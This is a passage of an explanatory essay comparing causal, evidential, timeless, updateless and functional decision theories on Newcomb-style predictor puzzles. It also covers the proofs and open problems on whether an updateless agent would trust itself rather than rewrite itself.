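A sophisticated causal agent starts with the second choice. She trusts the predictor, so she will bet "accurate", which leaves the first and third rows. If she thinks the predictor expected her to one-box, she will one-box, because that gives her $125 and two-boxing gives her only $25. If she thinks the predictor expected her to two-box, she will two-box, because that gives her $25 and one-boxing loses $75.

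But the fourth row is $50 better than the first in both columns, and the second row is $50 better than the third. Whichever plan she carries out, she knows of another that would certainly have paid her more. Ahmed argues that any reason to accept the dominance principle for single acts is also a reason to accept it for sequences of acts, so a causal theorist cannot accept it only for single acts.

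Schwarz replies that an agent controls only her present choice and should treat her later choices as she would another person's. Two people who defect in a prisoner's dilemma would both have done better if both had cooperated, but this doesn't show that either made a mistake, because neither could bring about the better result alone. Similarly, an agent who is about to one-box cannot move to the fourth row, because she knows she will bet "accurate" whatever she does now.

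Schwarz admits that his preferred version of CDT violates dynamic consistency. Suppose the agent may also decide how many boxes to take by tossing a coin whose outcome the predictor can't foresee. If she could choose a whole plan at once, this version would have her toss the coin and bet "inaccurate". When she chooses one step at a time, it has her one-box and bet "accurate". Schwarz thinks this inconsistency is acceptable because nobody actually gets to choose the whole plan.

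The expected payoffs support him. The coin plan pays $75 on average, but an agent who one-boxes and bets "accurate" can expect nearly $125, because the predictor is almost certainly right. Ahmed's case therefore shows that a causal agent can break her own dominance principle over two steps, but it doesn't cost her money.

### Selling boxes to a causal agent

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's case, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may purchase one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no coin or other random device that she can't predict.

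Whichever box he buys has a 25 percent chance of holding $3, so on average the seller makes $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. An evidential buyer therefore keeps his money. A causal buyer reasons from what is already in the boxes. At most one of them is empty, so the probabilities that each is empty add up to no more than 1. At least one box is therefore at least 50 percent likely to hold the money. Buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by his calculation, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he regards his purchase as evidence that the box is probably empty and wishes he had chosen differently.

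This is only an average loss, and causal and evidential theorists disagree about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step that makes the loss certain:

1. On Sunday the seller makes her prediction and fills the boxes.
2. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20.
3. On Tuesday, if he hasn't paid, she offers him the boxes.

On Monday the buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday unless he pays not to. He forecasts the result as an outsider would and expects to lose $0.25 on the box, so he pays $0.20 to avoid buying it. He has lost money for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. This is a Dutch book, a set of deals that guarantees a loss.

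Using another theory on Monday wouldn't help, because an evidential agent who expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay. Schwarz's reply to Ahmed also applies here. The buyer pays on Monday to protect himself from what he will do on Tuesday, which he cannot yet control. That explains why he pays, but it makes his own future use of CDT a risk worth paying to avoid.

Oesterheld and Conitzer think this inconsistency is harder to defend than the one in Newcomb's problem, where the scan happens between the agent's two evaluations and ends her influence over the box. In this case, the seller filled the boxes on Sunday, and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. Yet the buyer expects to lose $0.25 when he forecasts the purchase and to gain at least $0.50 when he chooses it.

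### Can CDT avoid the loss?

The seller only has to predict the buyer slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection a causal theorist might raise that no seller could predict well enough. If the seller is right 55 percent of the time, she can put $2.10 in each box instead of $3. The buyer still values one of them at $1.05 or more, and the seller still makes about 5 cents per sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that people are predictable even when it is to their disadvantage. An online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly won 61 percent more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

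If the buyer has a coin that the seller can't predict, he can toss it to choose a box and come out ahead. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin, and a seller who can see him toss it could respond by emptying both boxes. The buyer would then have a causal reason not to toss it, and the original problem would return.

Ratifiability, the test of whether an act still looks best once the agent has decided on it, does not help either, because no option passes. If the buyer has decided on the first box, the second looks better, and vice versa. If he has decided to buy nothing, both boxes are probably full, so he should buy one.

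Joyce's *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* defends CDT against similar cases in which agents make choices they know they will regret. He argues that critics have the agent choose before she has used all her information about what her acts would cause. In the seller's game, however, more deliberation may not be enough. If the buyer deliberates until he thinks the two boxes are equally likely to be empty, each still looks worth $1.50, so he buys one, and a seller who can predict how he breaks the tie still profits.

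Another proposal is for the buyer to follow the complete plan that CDT would have chosen in advance. He then turns down Monday's offer, because buying nothing is better than paying $0.20 to cancel the sale, and he avoids the certain loss. But if the plan is made on Monday, the boxes are already full or empty, and he still buys one on Tuesday. A plan made on Saturday, before the prediction, would have him buy nothing. His choice therefore depends on an arbitrary date, as it does for son-of-CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with an agent who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, is scanned on Friday and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the plan that looked best before her first decision, she one-boxes, because that plan predates the scan. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision would come after the scan, and she would two-box.

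The revision that keeps most of CDT gives the buyer several probability distributions instead of one. In some, the first box is probably empty, and in others the second one is. If he judges each purchase by the distribution that makes it look worst, he buys neither box. He still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is $1,000 better under every distribution. For the same reason, a machine built this way would still want to rewrite itself at noon if it expected a scan at 13:00.

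## How do timeless, updateless and functional decision theory choose?

In Newcomb's problem, an agent using causal decision theory compares the consequences of taking one box with those of taking two. The predictor has already made its forecast, so neither action affects it. But her action only carries out the result of a calculation, and the predictor made the forecast by working through that calculation or a good model of it. Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory all have the agent choose the calculation's result instead of the physical action. They differ in how she treats what she has already observed, and in whether she chooses a single action or a whole policy.

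### Two calculators

Suppose a factory builds two calculators, sets both to multiply 123 by 456, and sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. You have inspected every part of both machines but have not worked out the answer yourself. When you see 56,088 on the Venus display, you know the Mars display shows the same number, although neither machine affects the other.

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) uses this example to argue that an ordinary causal graph needs another node for the unknown answer to 123 × 456, with an arrow from it to each calculator. If two sealed envelopes hold copies of the same letter, opening one tells you what is in the other only if you haven't already read the letter. Similarly, if neither of two events in a causal graph causes the other and you know all their common causes, you should normally treat them as independent.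 You know everything about the factory and the machines, yet you still expect the displays to match, so the graph must be missing a common cause.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. This can hold without a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share some history, but if humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still agree.

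Things that match by coincidence do not subjunctively depend on each other. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence, so when a scribe copies down the Paris calculator's answer, what the scribe writes depends on that answer both causally and subjunctively.

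In Newcomb's problem, the agent is one calculator and the predictor's model of her is the other. An imperfect model will sometimes give a different answer from hers, as a malfunctioning calculator would, but their answers remain connected.

### Timeless decision theory

Timeless decision theory (TDT) came first. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) puts it in one sentence, which begins: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The sentence goes on to include every other copy and simulation of that computation. As a formula, the expected utility of an action a is:

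EU(a) = Σ P(this computation outputs a □→ o | the rest of the universe) · U(o)

The symbol □→ means "if the left side were true, the right side would be". To apply the formula, the agent goes through four steps:

1. She draws a causal graph that includes nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations, her own among them.
2. She conditions on what she knows, including the beliefs and desires from which her own computation starts.
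3. For each action, she cuts the arrows leading into the node for her own output, sets the node to that action, and recalculates everything downstream.
4. She performs the action with the highest expected utility.

A causal agent does nearly the same thing, but she cuts the graph at her physical act. A timeless agent cuts it at the computation's output, so the change affects both the act and the forecast, and she takes one box.

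The cut in step 3 separates an agent's output from the reasoning that produces it, which also prevents a mistaken inference. Suppose one action is worth 7 and another is worth 6. An agent who knows that she maximises utility, and who has already valued the first action at 7, might otherwise reason that if she chose the second, it would have to be worth at least 7.

A timeless agent updates on her observations, but in step 3 she recalculates anything downstream of her output, even if she already knows it. In Parfit's hitchhiker, once she has reached the city, she knows that the driver rescued her, but the rescue depended on a forecast of her computation. She calculates that if her computation had output "refuse", she would still be in the desert, so she pays.

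An agent who follows timeless decision theory refuses to pay in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. The coin toss doesn't depend on her computation, so once she has seen heads, she gives no weight to what would have happened on tails.

These early works do not give a complete algorithm for TDT. In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky described the procedure in words and postponed the formal version because he wanted to add steps related to Jeffrey's test of ratifiability.

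### UDT 1.0

While Yudkowsky's theory was still unpublished, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) combined ideas from the same online forum into an alternative. It became known as updateless decision theory, and its first version is now called UDT 1.0.

Dai treats the agent as a program, S, that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The physical world is a larger program that runs S, perhaps in several places, such as inside a predictor's simulation of the agent. The agent isn't sure which program the world is, so it starts with a prior over many of them. For each possible output, it works out how all these programs would run if S returned that output on the present input. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility across all the programs.

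We can write this in the same form as the earlier theories, with x for the observation:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | my policy assigns a to x) · U(o)

P is the agent's prior, which stays the same whatever the agent observes. The agent uses the observation x only to identify which entry in its policy it is filling in. An evidential agent would condition on having observed x as well as on the action, and a timeless agent would also use x to rule out worlds. Dai assumed that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" would supply the probabilities but left open how to build one.

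An agent like this can still act as if it learns from what it sees. Dai shows this with an urn that contains five red and five white balls, drawn without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it earns a score that is highest on average when its stated probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose the first ball is red. The agent doesn't rule out the orderings that begin with a white ball, but what it says next affects its score only in those that begin with a red one. The second ball is also red in four-ninths of these, so the agent's best answer is 4/9, which is the conditional probability.

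UDT 1.0 departs from ordinary updating when the agent's output after one observation also matters in worlds where it observed something else. This can happen when a predictor in those worlds acts on what the agent would have done after the first observation.

### The red and green buttons

UDT 1.0 has trouble coordinating with itself. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must press a red or a green button on each of two turns. After the first turn, the experimenter erases the agent's memory of the press and tells it that it is now on its second turn. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these payoffs on both turns.

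Since "first turn" and "second turn" are different observations, UDT 1.0 chooses the two presses separately. Let r be the probability the agent gives to pressing red on the other turn, and suppose that it doesn't treat its present choice as evidence about that press. Then:

Red: r × $5

Green: (1 − r) × $10

Red is better when r is above two-thirds. If r is 0.8, red is worth $4 and green only $2. An agent that holds this belief on both turns presses red twice and gets $5. Its belief about itself turns out to be accurate, but it could have had $10.

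If the experimenter doesn't tell the agent which turn it is, UDT 1.0 always presses green. The two observations are then identical, so its policy must assign the same action to both, and the agent compares $10 for green with $5 for red.

Dai's correction, published in 2010 and now called UDT 1.1, is to score whole policies. With π for a policy, the formula becomes:

EU(π) = Σ P(o | my policy is π) · U(o)

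UDT 1.1 finds the best policy and then takes the action that policy assigns to its present observation. In the button problem, there are four possible policies. Pressing green on both turns pays $10, pressing red on both turns pays $5, and the two mixed policies pay nothing. UDT 1.1 therefore presses green, regardless of what it would have guessed about its choice on the other turn.

The disadvantage of choosing a whole policy at once is the number of policies. An agent choosing between two buttons has four policies if there are two possible observations, but more than a million if there are twenty. Demski and colleagues think it isn't feasible to build a powerful agent that works out its response to every possible observation in one computation.

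### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) keeps the causal agent's method of cutting a graph, but it moves the cut and changes the use of observations. Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent beliefs P, a graph G of how things depend on one another, and an observation x. In the notation above, their formula is:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) · U(o)

FDT(P, G, x) is a node in the agent's model that stands for the output of her own decision function on these inputs. A causal agent applies the do-operator to her physical act and separately conditions on her observation, x. A functional agent applies the do-operator to the node, and x appears only in the node's name. If she sees something different, she sets a different node, but she doesn't condition her beliefs on what she saw.

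The formula is self-referential, because the agent's model has to contain a node for the calculation that uses the model. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is harmless, because the agent can have a name for the output before she knows what it is, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build a structure that contains an accurate description of itself. A more serious problem is that the agent needs the graph G as an input, and nobody knows how to construct it in general.

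In Newcomb's problem, the graph has an arrow from the agent's decision function to her act and another to the prediction. If she sets the function's output to "one-box", she one-boxes and the probability that the closed box is full becomes 0.99. If she sets it to "two-box", that probability becomes 0.01. One-boxing is therefore worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so she takes one box. An evidential agent would calculate the same figures, but she would count any correlation between her act and the million, while a functional agent counts only what depends on her decision function.

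This makes a difference in the smoking lesion. The lesion doesn't contain a model of the agent or work out what she will decide, so the graph has no arrow from her decision function to the lesion. If p is the probability that she will die of cancer, setting the function's output leaves p unchanged:

Smoking: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Refraining: (1 − p) × $1,000,000

She smokes, so she both one-boxes and smokes, which Gibbard and Harper thought inconsistent.

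Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of inconsistency with a test from the 2010 paper on TDT. In the test, a causal agent has two chances to bind herself. Before the predictor scans her, she can commit to taking only one box, and before any cancer spreads, she can commit to never smoking. She makes the first commitment because it makes the million more likely, but not the second, because it does nothing for her health. So Newcomb's problem and the smoking problem differ even by a causal agent's standards. A causal theorist can grant this and still insist that the difference no longer matters once the predictor has left. The test therefore rebuts the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that one-boxing is right.

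### What if the lesion affects the decision?

The smoking verdict depends on the graph having no arrow between the decision function and the lesion. But the lesion is supposed to make people smoke, and it might do so by changing how they decide.

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper addresses this with a version involving chewing gum. A gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and makes them chew gum, which protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 percent of those who chew gum die, compared with 99 percent of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Yudkowsky supposes that people with the gene run one decision computation and people without it run another.

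The gene then determines which computation a person runs but not what that computation outputs. If an agent with the gene imagines her computation returning "no gum", she has to imagine everyone with the gene giving up gum. Avoiding gum would no longer be a sign of lacking the gene, and more people with the gene would die, so she chews the gum.

UDT needs a similar assumption. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil (2010) says that a lesion that affects the choice has in effect written part of the agent's code before the agent could control it. An updateless agent ignores that part and the correlation with it, so it smokes. One reader objected that reframing the problem to get the correct answer seemed like cheating. The objection has some force, because the verdict depends on which computations we assume people run, and the problem doesn't specify them.

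### Sorting the theories on two axes

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) classifies these theories by the kind of dependence the agent tracks and by whether she updates. An evidential agent conditions on her choice, a causal agent intervenes in a model of physical causes, and a functional agent intervenes in a model where changing a decision rule changes every copy of it. An updateful agent evaluates an action after conditioning on her observations, while an updateless agent evaluates her whole decision rule without conditioning on them.

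The table shows what each of the six resulting theories recommends in Newcomb's problem, in a transparent version where the agent sees the million before choosing, and in the prisoner's dilemma with a twin.

| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| CDT | two-box | two-box | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
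| Updateless CDT | one-box | one-box | defect |
| FDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT one-boxes because the prediction is a physical effect of the agent's decision rule. It still defects against a twin, because changing one player's rule does not physically change the other's. Updateful FDT cooperates with the twin but takes both boxes when they are transparent and it can see the million. An agent who wants to one-box in the transparent case and cooperate with the twin therefore has to stop updating and track something other than physical causes.

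TDT doesn't exactly match any row. Like updateful FDT, it updates on a coin toss, but it recalculates a prediction the agent has already seen, which updateful FDT doesn't do.

UDT is also hard to classify. Dai meant it to be evidential, but MacDermott and colleagues prefer to group it with FDT because it seems to disagree with updateless EDT about the smoking lesion. They also note that UDT and FDT are hard to compare because neither has a full formal definition. For practical purposes, they think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. Updateless EDT needs only probabilities that one can estimate by watching similar agents, whereas FDT needs to know what would happen if a computation had a different output, and nobody can say, even in principle, how to observe that.

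Neither axis distinguishes choosing one action from choosing a whole policy, so UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 fall in the same place even though they can press different buttons. FDT also comes in both forms. The published formula picks one action for the current observation, but in a footnote Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that picks policies, and that the difference matters in some multi-agent problems. The one-action version seems to share UDT 1.0's difficulty with the buttons, since "first turn" and "second turn" are different inputs and so correspond to different nodes.

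### Forerunners

Several philosophers had developed parts of these theories independently. MacDermott and colleagues credit Gauthier (1994) and Christopher Meacham (2010) with proposing that agents choose the best policy instead of the best action. Meacham also ruled out policies that would make every forecast false, such as taking one box only when the million is missing. Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012, first version 2003) argues for one-boxing within CDT. He separates an act from the decision behind it and treats the decision as a common cause of the act and the prediction. He still advises someone with a harmless desire to smoke to do so. His account requires the agent to have been committed to one-boxing before the predictor examined her, perhaps without ever having thought about it. He concedes that this requirement may be the weak part of his account.

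Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real* introduced the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. In 2009 he proposed that an agent should choose which facts to ignore when she compares her actions, and repeat this choice until it no longer changes. Yudkowsky objected that the result depends on the theory she starts from. If she starts from CDT, for example, she settles on son-of-CDT.

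## Can it be proved that an updateless agent will not want to change itself?

An updateless agent acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to acting before it observed anything, so it should have no use for commitments. But when Demski and colleagues wrote *Understanding Trust* in 2025, they knew of no published proof that such an agent would leave itself unchanged. Earlier work on self-trust had mostly dealt with agents that act only on what they can prove, and those agents face a logical obstacle.

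### Löb's theorem

Suppose a machine may perform an act only if it can prove that the act is safe. It is considering building a successor with the same rule and axioms. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, but it can prove that the successor will never act without a proof of safety. To approve the successor, it must also prove that if these axioms prove an act is safe, then the act is safe.

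Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, blocks that step. By the theorem, if a system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if Q is provable, then Q is true", then it can already prove Q. The machine can therefore approve in advance only the acts that it can already prove safe, so it would have to do all the successor's thinking itself. Adding an axiom that whatever the machine proves is true would not help. The axiom would apply to the statement 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem the machine could then prove that 0 = 1.

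The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then Q is true". Suppose the system can already prove "if Q is provable, then Q is true". It can then reason as follows:

1. If L is provable, then it is also provable that L is provable, because the system can check its own proofs.
2. L and "L is provable" together imply Q. So if L is provable, Q is provable.
3. If Q is provable, Q is true. So if L is provable, Q is true.
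4. Step 3 is the sentence L, so the system has just proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and by step 3, Q is true.

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described what this means for self-modifying agents. A machine can still trust a successor with weaker axioms, since a stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is sound. But if each machine's axioms are those of its successor plus the claim that the successor's axioms are sound, a machine ten levels up can have only ten generations of descendants before no weaker system is left to pass on. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources.

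### Replacing proof with probability

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. If we replace "Q is provable" with "my probability for Q is at least 90 percent", the theorem becomes the claim that a system can prove Q whenever it can prove "if my probability for Q is at least 90 percent, then Q is true".

Let Q be 0 = 1. The system can disprove this, so if it knows that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one, it can prove that its probability for 0 = 1 is below 90 percent. It can then prove the conditional, because it can prove that the "if" part is false. But it can't prove 0 = 1 unless its axioms are inconsistent, so the new version of the theorem fails.

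A system that deals only in proofs can't do the same, because it would have to prove that it will never prove 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent system of this kind. The probabilistic system avoids this problem because it has only approximate access to its own probabilities. Each judgement about one of its own judgements has to allow for a small extra error, so it can't complete the equivalent of step 1 exactly.

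Armstrong had removed an obstacle, but he had not shown that any particular agent would trust itself. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 announcement of a related result, said the problem was not yet solved and called for a version of the result a computer could run, with a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it. In 2018, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* listed conditions under which an expected utility maximiser would approve of successors like itself, but its author thought the proof might have serious problems.

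### A short proof for UDT 1.1

Demski and colleagues describe an agent by its policy, which we can picture as a table with an action for every observation. A self-modifying act overwrites some of the entries. They assume that for every such act, there is another that looks the same to an observer but leaves the table unchanged. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also go through the motions without changing anything.

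Any self-modifying policy then has an equivalent that modifies nothing, called its effective policy. To construct it, we replace the self-modifying act with its look-alike and change the table to list the actions that the self-modification would have forced. For example, suppose Parfit's hitchhiker can have a device fitted in the desert that will force her to pay in the city. If her policy is "have the device fitted, then refuse to pay", she will still pay, because the device overrides her refusal. Her effective policy is "pretend to have the device fitted, then pay".

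The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs an assumption called Policy Fairness: if two policies have the same effective policy, the agent gives them the same expected utility. Let π be any self-modifying policy and eff(π) its effective policy. Since eff(π) contains no modifications, its effective policy is itself, so π and eff(π) have the same effective policy. By Policy Fairness:

EU(π) = EU(eff(π))

For every policy that modifies the agent, there is an equally good one that doesn't. UDT 1.1 chooses among all policies at once, so it never strictly prefers one that modifies the agent.

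If the device costs $1, UDT 1.1 will turn it down, because the hitchhiker's expected loss is $10,991 with the device and $10,990 if she skips it and pays the driver anyway. A causal or evidential agent would still buy it, because it can't settle in the desert what it will choose in the city. The problem is just as fair to that agent, so Policy Fairness isn't enough for the proof, which also needs an agent that picks its whole policy using beliefs it held before its observations. *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 call for help with this research, describes tiling as a severe requirement that rules out many decision theories that might otherwise seem good.

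Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this proof. UDT 1.1 works out its whole policy in one calculation, so an earlier agent never has to trust a later one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had set a harder standard, the Vingean Principle, under which a result about self-trust should hold even when the earlier agent can't predict what the later one will do.

### Trusting a choice you cannot foresee

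UDT 1.0 is a better candidate for such a result because it chooses one action at a time and may be unsure how it will choose the others. But that uncertainty can give it a good reason to change itself. In the problem with the red and green buttons, an agent that is 80 percent confident of pressing red on the other turn presses red, which it values at $4. Pressing green and rewiring itself to press green on the second turn is worth $10, so it would rewire itself if it could.

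A second theorem excludes cases like this with an assumption called Policy Coordination. It requires that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's actual policy, each action in it, judged separately, must look at least as good as the action the agent takes. The button problem violates this condition because pressing green twice is the best policy, but green looks worse than red on either turn.

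Suppose Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination both hold, and the agent strictly prefers some self-modifying act. That act is then part of its actual policy. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of this policy is just as good, so by Policy Coordination the harmless look-alike must seem at least as good as the modification, which contradicts the strict preference. Demski and colleagues object to their own theorem because it assumes that the agent thinks its decisions are good, which they call "bold and unjustifiable".

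Their third theorem replaces these two assumptions with five. Suppose that on Monday the agent can install a switch that will force it to take a particular action on Tuesday.

- Limited Self-Modification: a modification changes the response to exactly one other observation and can't force a further modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: fitting the switch is worth the same as pretending to fit it, if the agent's policy already contains the action that the switch would force.
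- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0 on both days, but it need not know what it will choose.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that UDT 1.0's choice on Tuesday will be Tuesday's half of the best pair of actions for the two days.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent expects to do at least as well as the best pair if it chooses well on Monday and its Tuesday self takes that pair's second half, whatever it turns out to be. ("Argmax" means the option with the highest value.)

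"Best pair" here means the best pair in which the Monday action modifies nothing. The proof then compares the switch with leaving Tuesday alone:

1. Fitting the switch is worth the same as pretending to fit it and taking the forced action on Tuesday, by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. Those two actions are one of the available pairs, so they are worth no more than the best pair.
3. The best pair is worth no more than choosing well on Monday and having Tuesday's self take the second half, by Faith in Joint Argmax.
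4. By Action Coordination, the second half is what UDT 1.0 will choose on Tuesday, and the agent already knows that it will follow UDT 1.0. So the value in step 3 is just the value of the best Monday action that modifies nothing.

The switch is therefore worth no more than that action. The agent doesn't have to predict what it will do on Tuesday, so this theorem comes much closer to the Vingean Principle.

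The two most important assumptions are Action Coordination, which rules out the button problem as Policy Coordination did, and Faith in Joint Argmax, which rules out self-doubt. Suppose the best pair is worth $10, and the agent can see on Monday which switch would secure it. But it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its Tuesday calculation will get the values wrong and pick an action that earns nothing. Leaving the choice to that calculation is then worth $9, so the agent installs the switch.

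Demski and colleagues admit that the assumption is strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean Principle. An agent this confident in its later calculations has little reason to overrule them. The theorem would be more informative if it derived some of that confidence from how the agent reasons.

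The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. A framework that Paul Christiano and others developed in 2013 can handle these without contradiction, but no real computer could run it.

### Attempts to weaken the assumptions

After a talk by Demski, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested improving the theorems by letting instances of an updateless agent communicate. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes*, Demski (abramdemski, 2025) says his first informal proof sketch was "ultimately incorrect" and that he discarded several formal drafts. He used the language model Claude 4 to help work out the details.

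*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and undated manuscript that cites work from September 2025, relaxes the strongest assumption by allowing the agent to undervalue its later choice by up to some amount ε. The rest of the proof doesn't magnify this error, so a self-modifying act can look better than the best alternative by at most ε. In the switch example, ε would be $1.

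The manuscript then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of choice and learns from the results. It argues that under further conditions, the average error shrinks to zero. One version of the argument relies on assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations are related. In another, the agent commits to keep trying every combination of actions, but in a shrinking share of rounds. An agent that gets only one chance can't use this method.

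Even if the proofs are right, an average error of zero is a weaker guarantee than the original theorem's. Suppose self-modification looks $1 better in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and no better in any other round. Over the first million rounds, this happens 1,000 times, so the average is a tenth of a cent per round, and it keeps falling towards zero. But the agent still strictly prefers to modify itself in infinitely many rounds, and a single irreversible change might end its use of UDT. The manuscript also still assumes Fine-Grained Fairness and a limit of one changed response per modification, and it lists the limit as an open problem.

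### Narrow changes and ties

Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches, and the modifications they consider are much simpler than a real rewrite of an agent. Every modification is certain to work. It replaces particular responses with fixed actions, and what it changes can't depend on the current policy. Modifications also can't loop or conflict with one another.

The theorem for UDT 1.1 lets one act change many responses, so it covers replacing a whole decision theory, which amounts to overwriting much of the table. The third theorem allows only one response to change at a time, so it doesn't cover an agent considering a complete rewrite, as the causal machine did at noon. Demski and his co-authors expect that others can relax this limit but not remove it for agents that learn from experience. Such an agent can't learn how good a permanent change is, because it would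 have to observe the consequences forever.

The theorems also show only that the agent does not *strictly* prefer to change itself. This is reflective consistency, which is weaker than reflective stability. If the agent can fit a switch for free, and the switch forces an action it would take anyway, Policy Fairness makes fitting the switch exactly as good as leaving it alone. UDT 1.1 may then do either, so the assumption used to prove consistency prevents stability in this case. If fitting the switch cost one cent, UDT 1.1 would leave it alone.

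### What counts as a fair problem

All these results depend on some form of fairness, which excludes problems like the Alphabetical Box. For Yudkowsky and Soares, a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. Their claims for FDT cover fair problems in which the agent has accurate beliefs.

They use this definition to answer causal theorists who say that Newcomb's problem punishes rational people. They count the problem as fair because the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to take both boxes, whatever their reasons. It would be unfair if the predictor scanned an agent's brain and left the box empty because she followed CDT. A problem that gave $1,000,000 to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem would also be unfair, because it would reward behaviour in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say they haven't been able to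 construct an intuitively fair problem where FDT does worse than a rival theory, but they don't claim to have proved that none exists.

Policy Fairness is stricter in some ways. It concerns what the agent expects, so the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that wrongly suspects someone of punishing updateless agents. It also assumes that the agent gets nothing from a real modification that it couldn't get from a perfect fake.

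That second condition can fail even when no one is trying to punish a way of thinking. In McClennen's game, Row trusts Column only if she can tell that Column will honour the trust. Suppose Row can't read Column's intentions but can inspect a device that forces Column to honour the trust, and would detect a fake. An updateless Column then gets 2 without the device and 2.8 with it, so she strictly prefers to use it. The theorem does not cover this case, although it is ordinary to pay for a commitment device that others can check.

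In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different problem with the informal definition. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. For example, a player might get $100 for pressing whichever of two buttons the copy doesn't press. If the copy presses left, everyone who presses right gets $100, however they decided, so the payoff seems to depend only on the act, as the definition requires. But Fiona can't win, because the copy always presses the same button she does, whereas Carl, who follows CDT, might win.

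Fiona could do better with a coin that the copy doesn't share, since she would win half the time. But we could build the same trap for any other theory by copying an agent who follows it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the game is intuitively unfair to Fiona, and that we should compare her result with Carl's against a copy of himself. They don't know whether a matching problem always exists for each theory, or how to find it in a principled and general way.

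The same game can give an updateless agent a reason to change itself. Suppose she can rewrite her code before the buttons appear but the copy can't, and she forgets the offer afterwards, so both see the same thing when they choose. If her original code presses left, the copy will press left, and she can get $100 by rewriting herself to press right. If she only pretends to rewrite herself and has a policy of pressing right, the copy presses right too, and she gets nothing. The real and pretended rewrites have the same effective policy but different payoffs, so Policy Fairness excludes the game. The game still looks fair by the informal definition, since anyone who presses a different button from the copy gets the $100. So whether her wish to rewrite herself counts against her theory depends on which definition we adopt.

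## Which puzzles about predictors do these theories resolve?

Defenders of updateless and functional decision theory usually count a puzzle as resolved if an agent who follows the theory does what she would have chosen before observing anything, without having to bind herself to it. She need not actually have thought about the puzzle beforehand. Soares and Fallenstein take the point of view of someone building an agent, who would want it to follow the best overall policy, or map from observations to actions. They add that the best policy is usually to update on what you see, so this standard often makes no difference.

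Critics such as Schwarz do not accept this as the test of a rational choice. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, he gives up dynamic consistency. On his view, an agent may have had good reason yesterday to commit to an act and still have no good reason to perform it today.

### Transparent Newcomb

In Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and one holds $1,000. The predictor, who is right 99 percent of the time, put $1,000,000 in the other if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if the agent saw both boxes full. The agent sees the million.

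Under CDT and EDT, taking both boxes is now worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. A CDT agent takes both because her choice can't empty the box. An EDT agent takes both because she can already see the million, so her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there.

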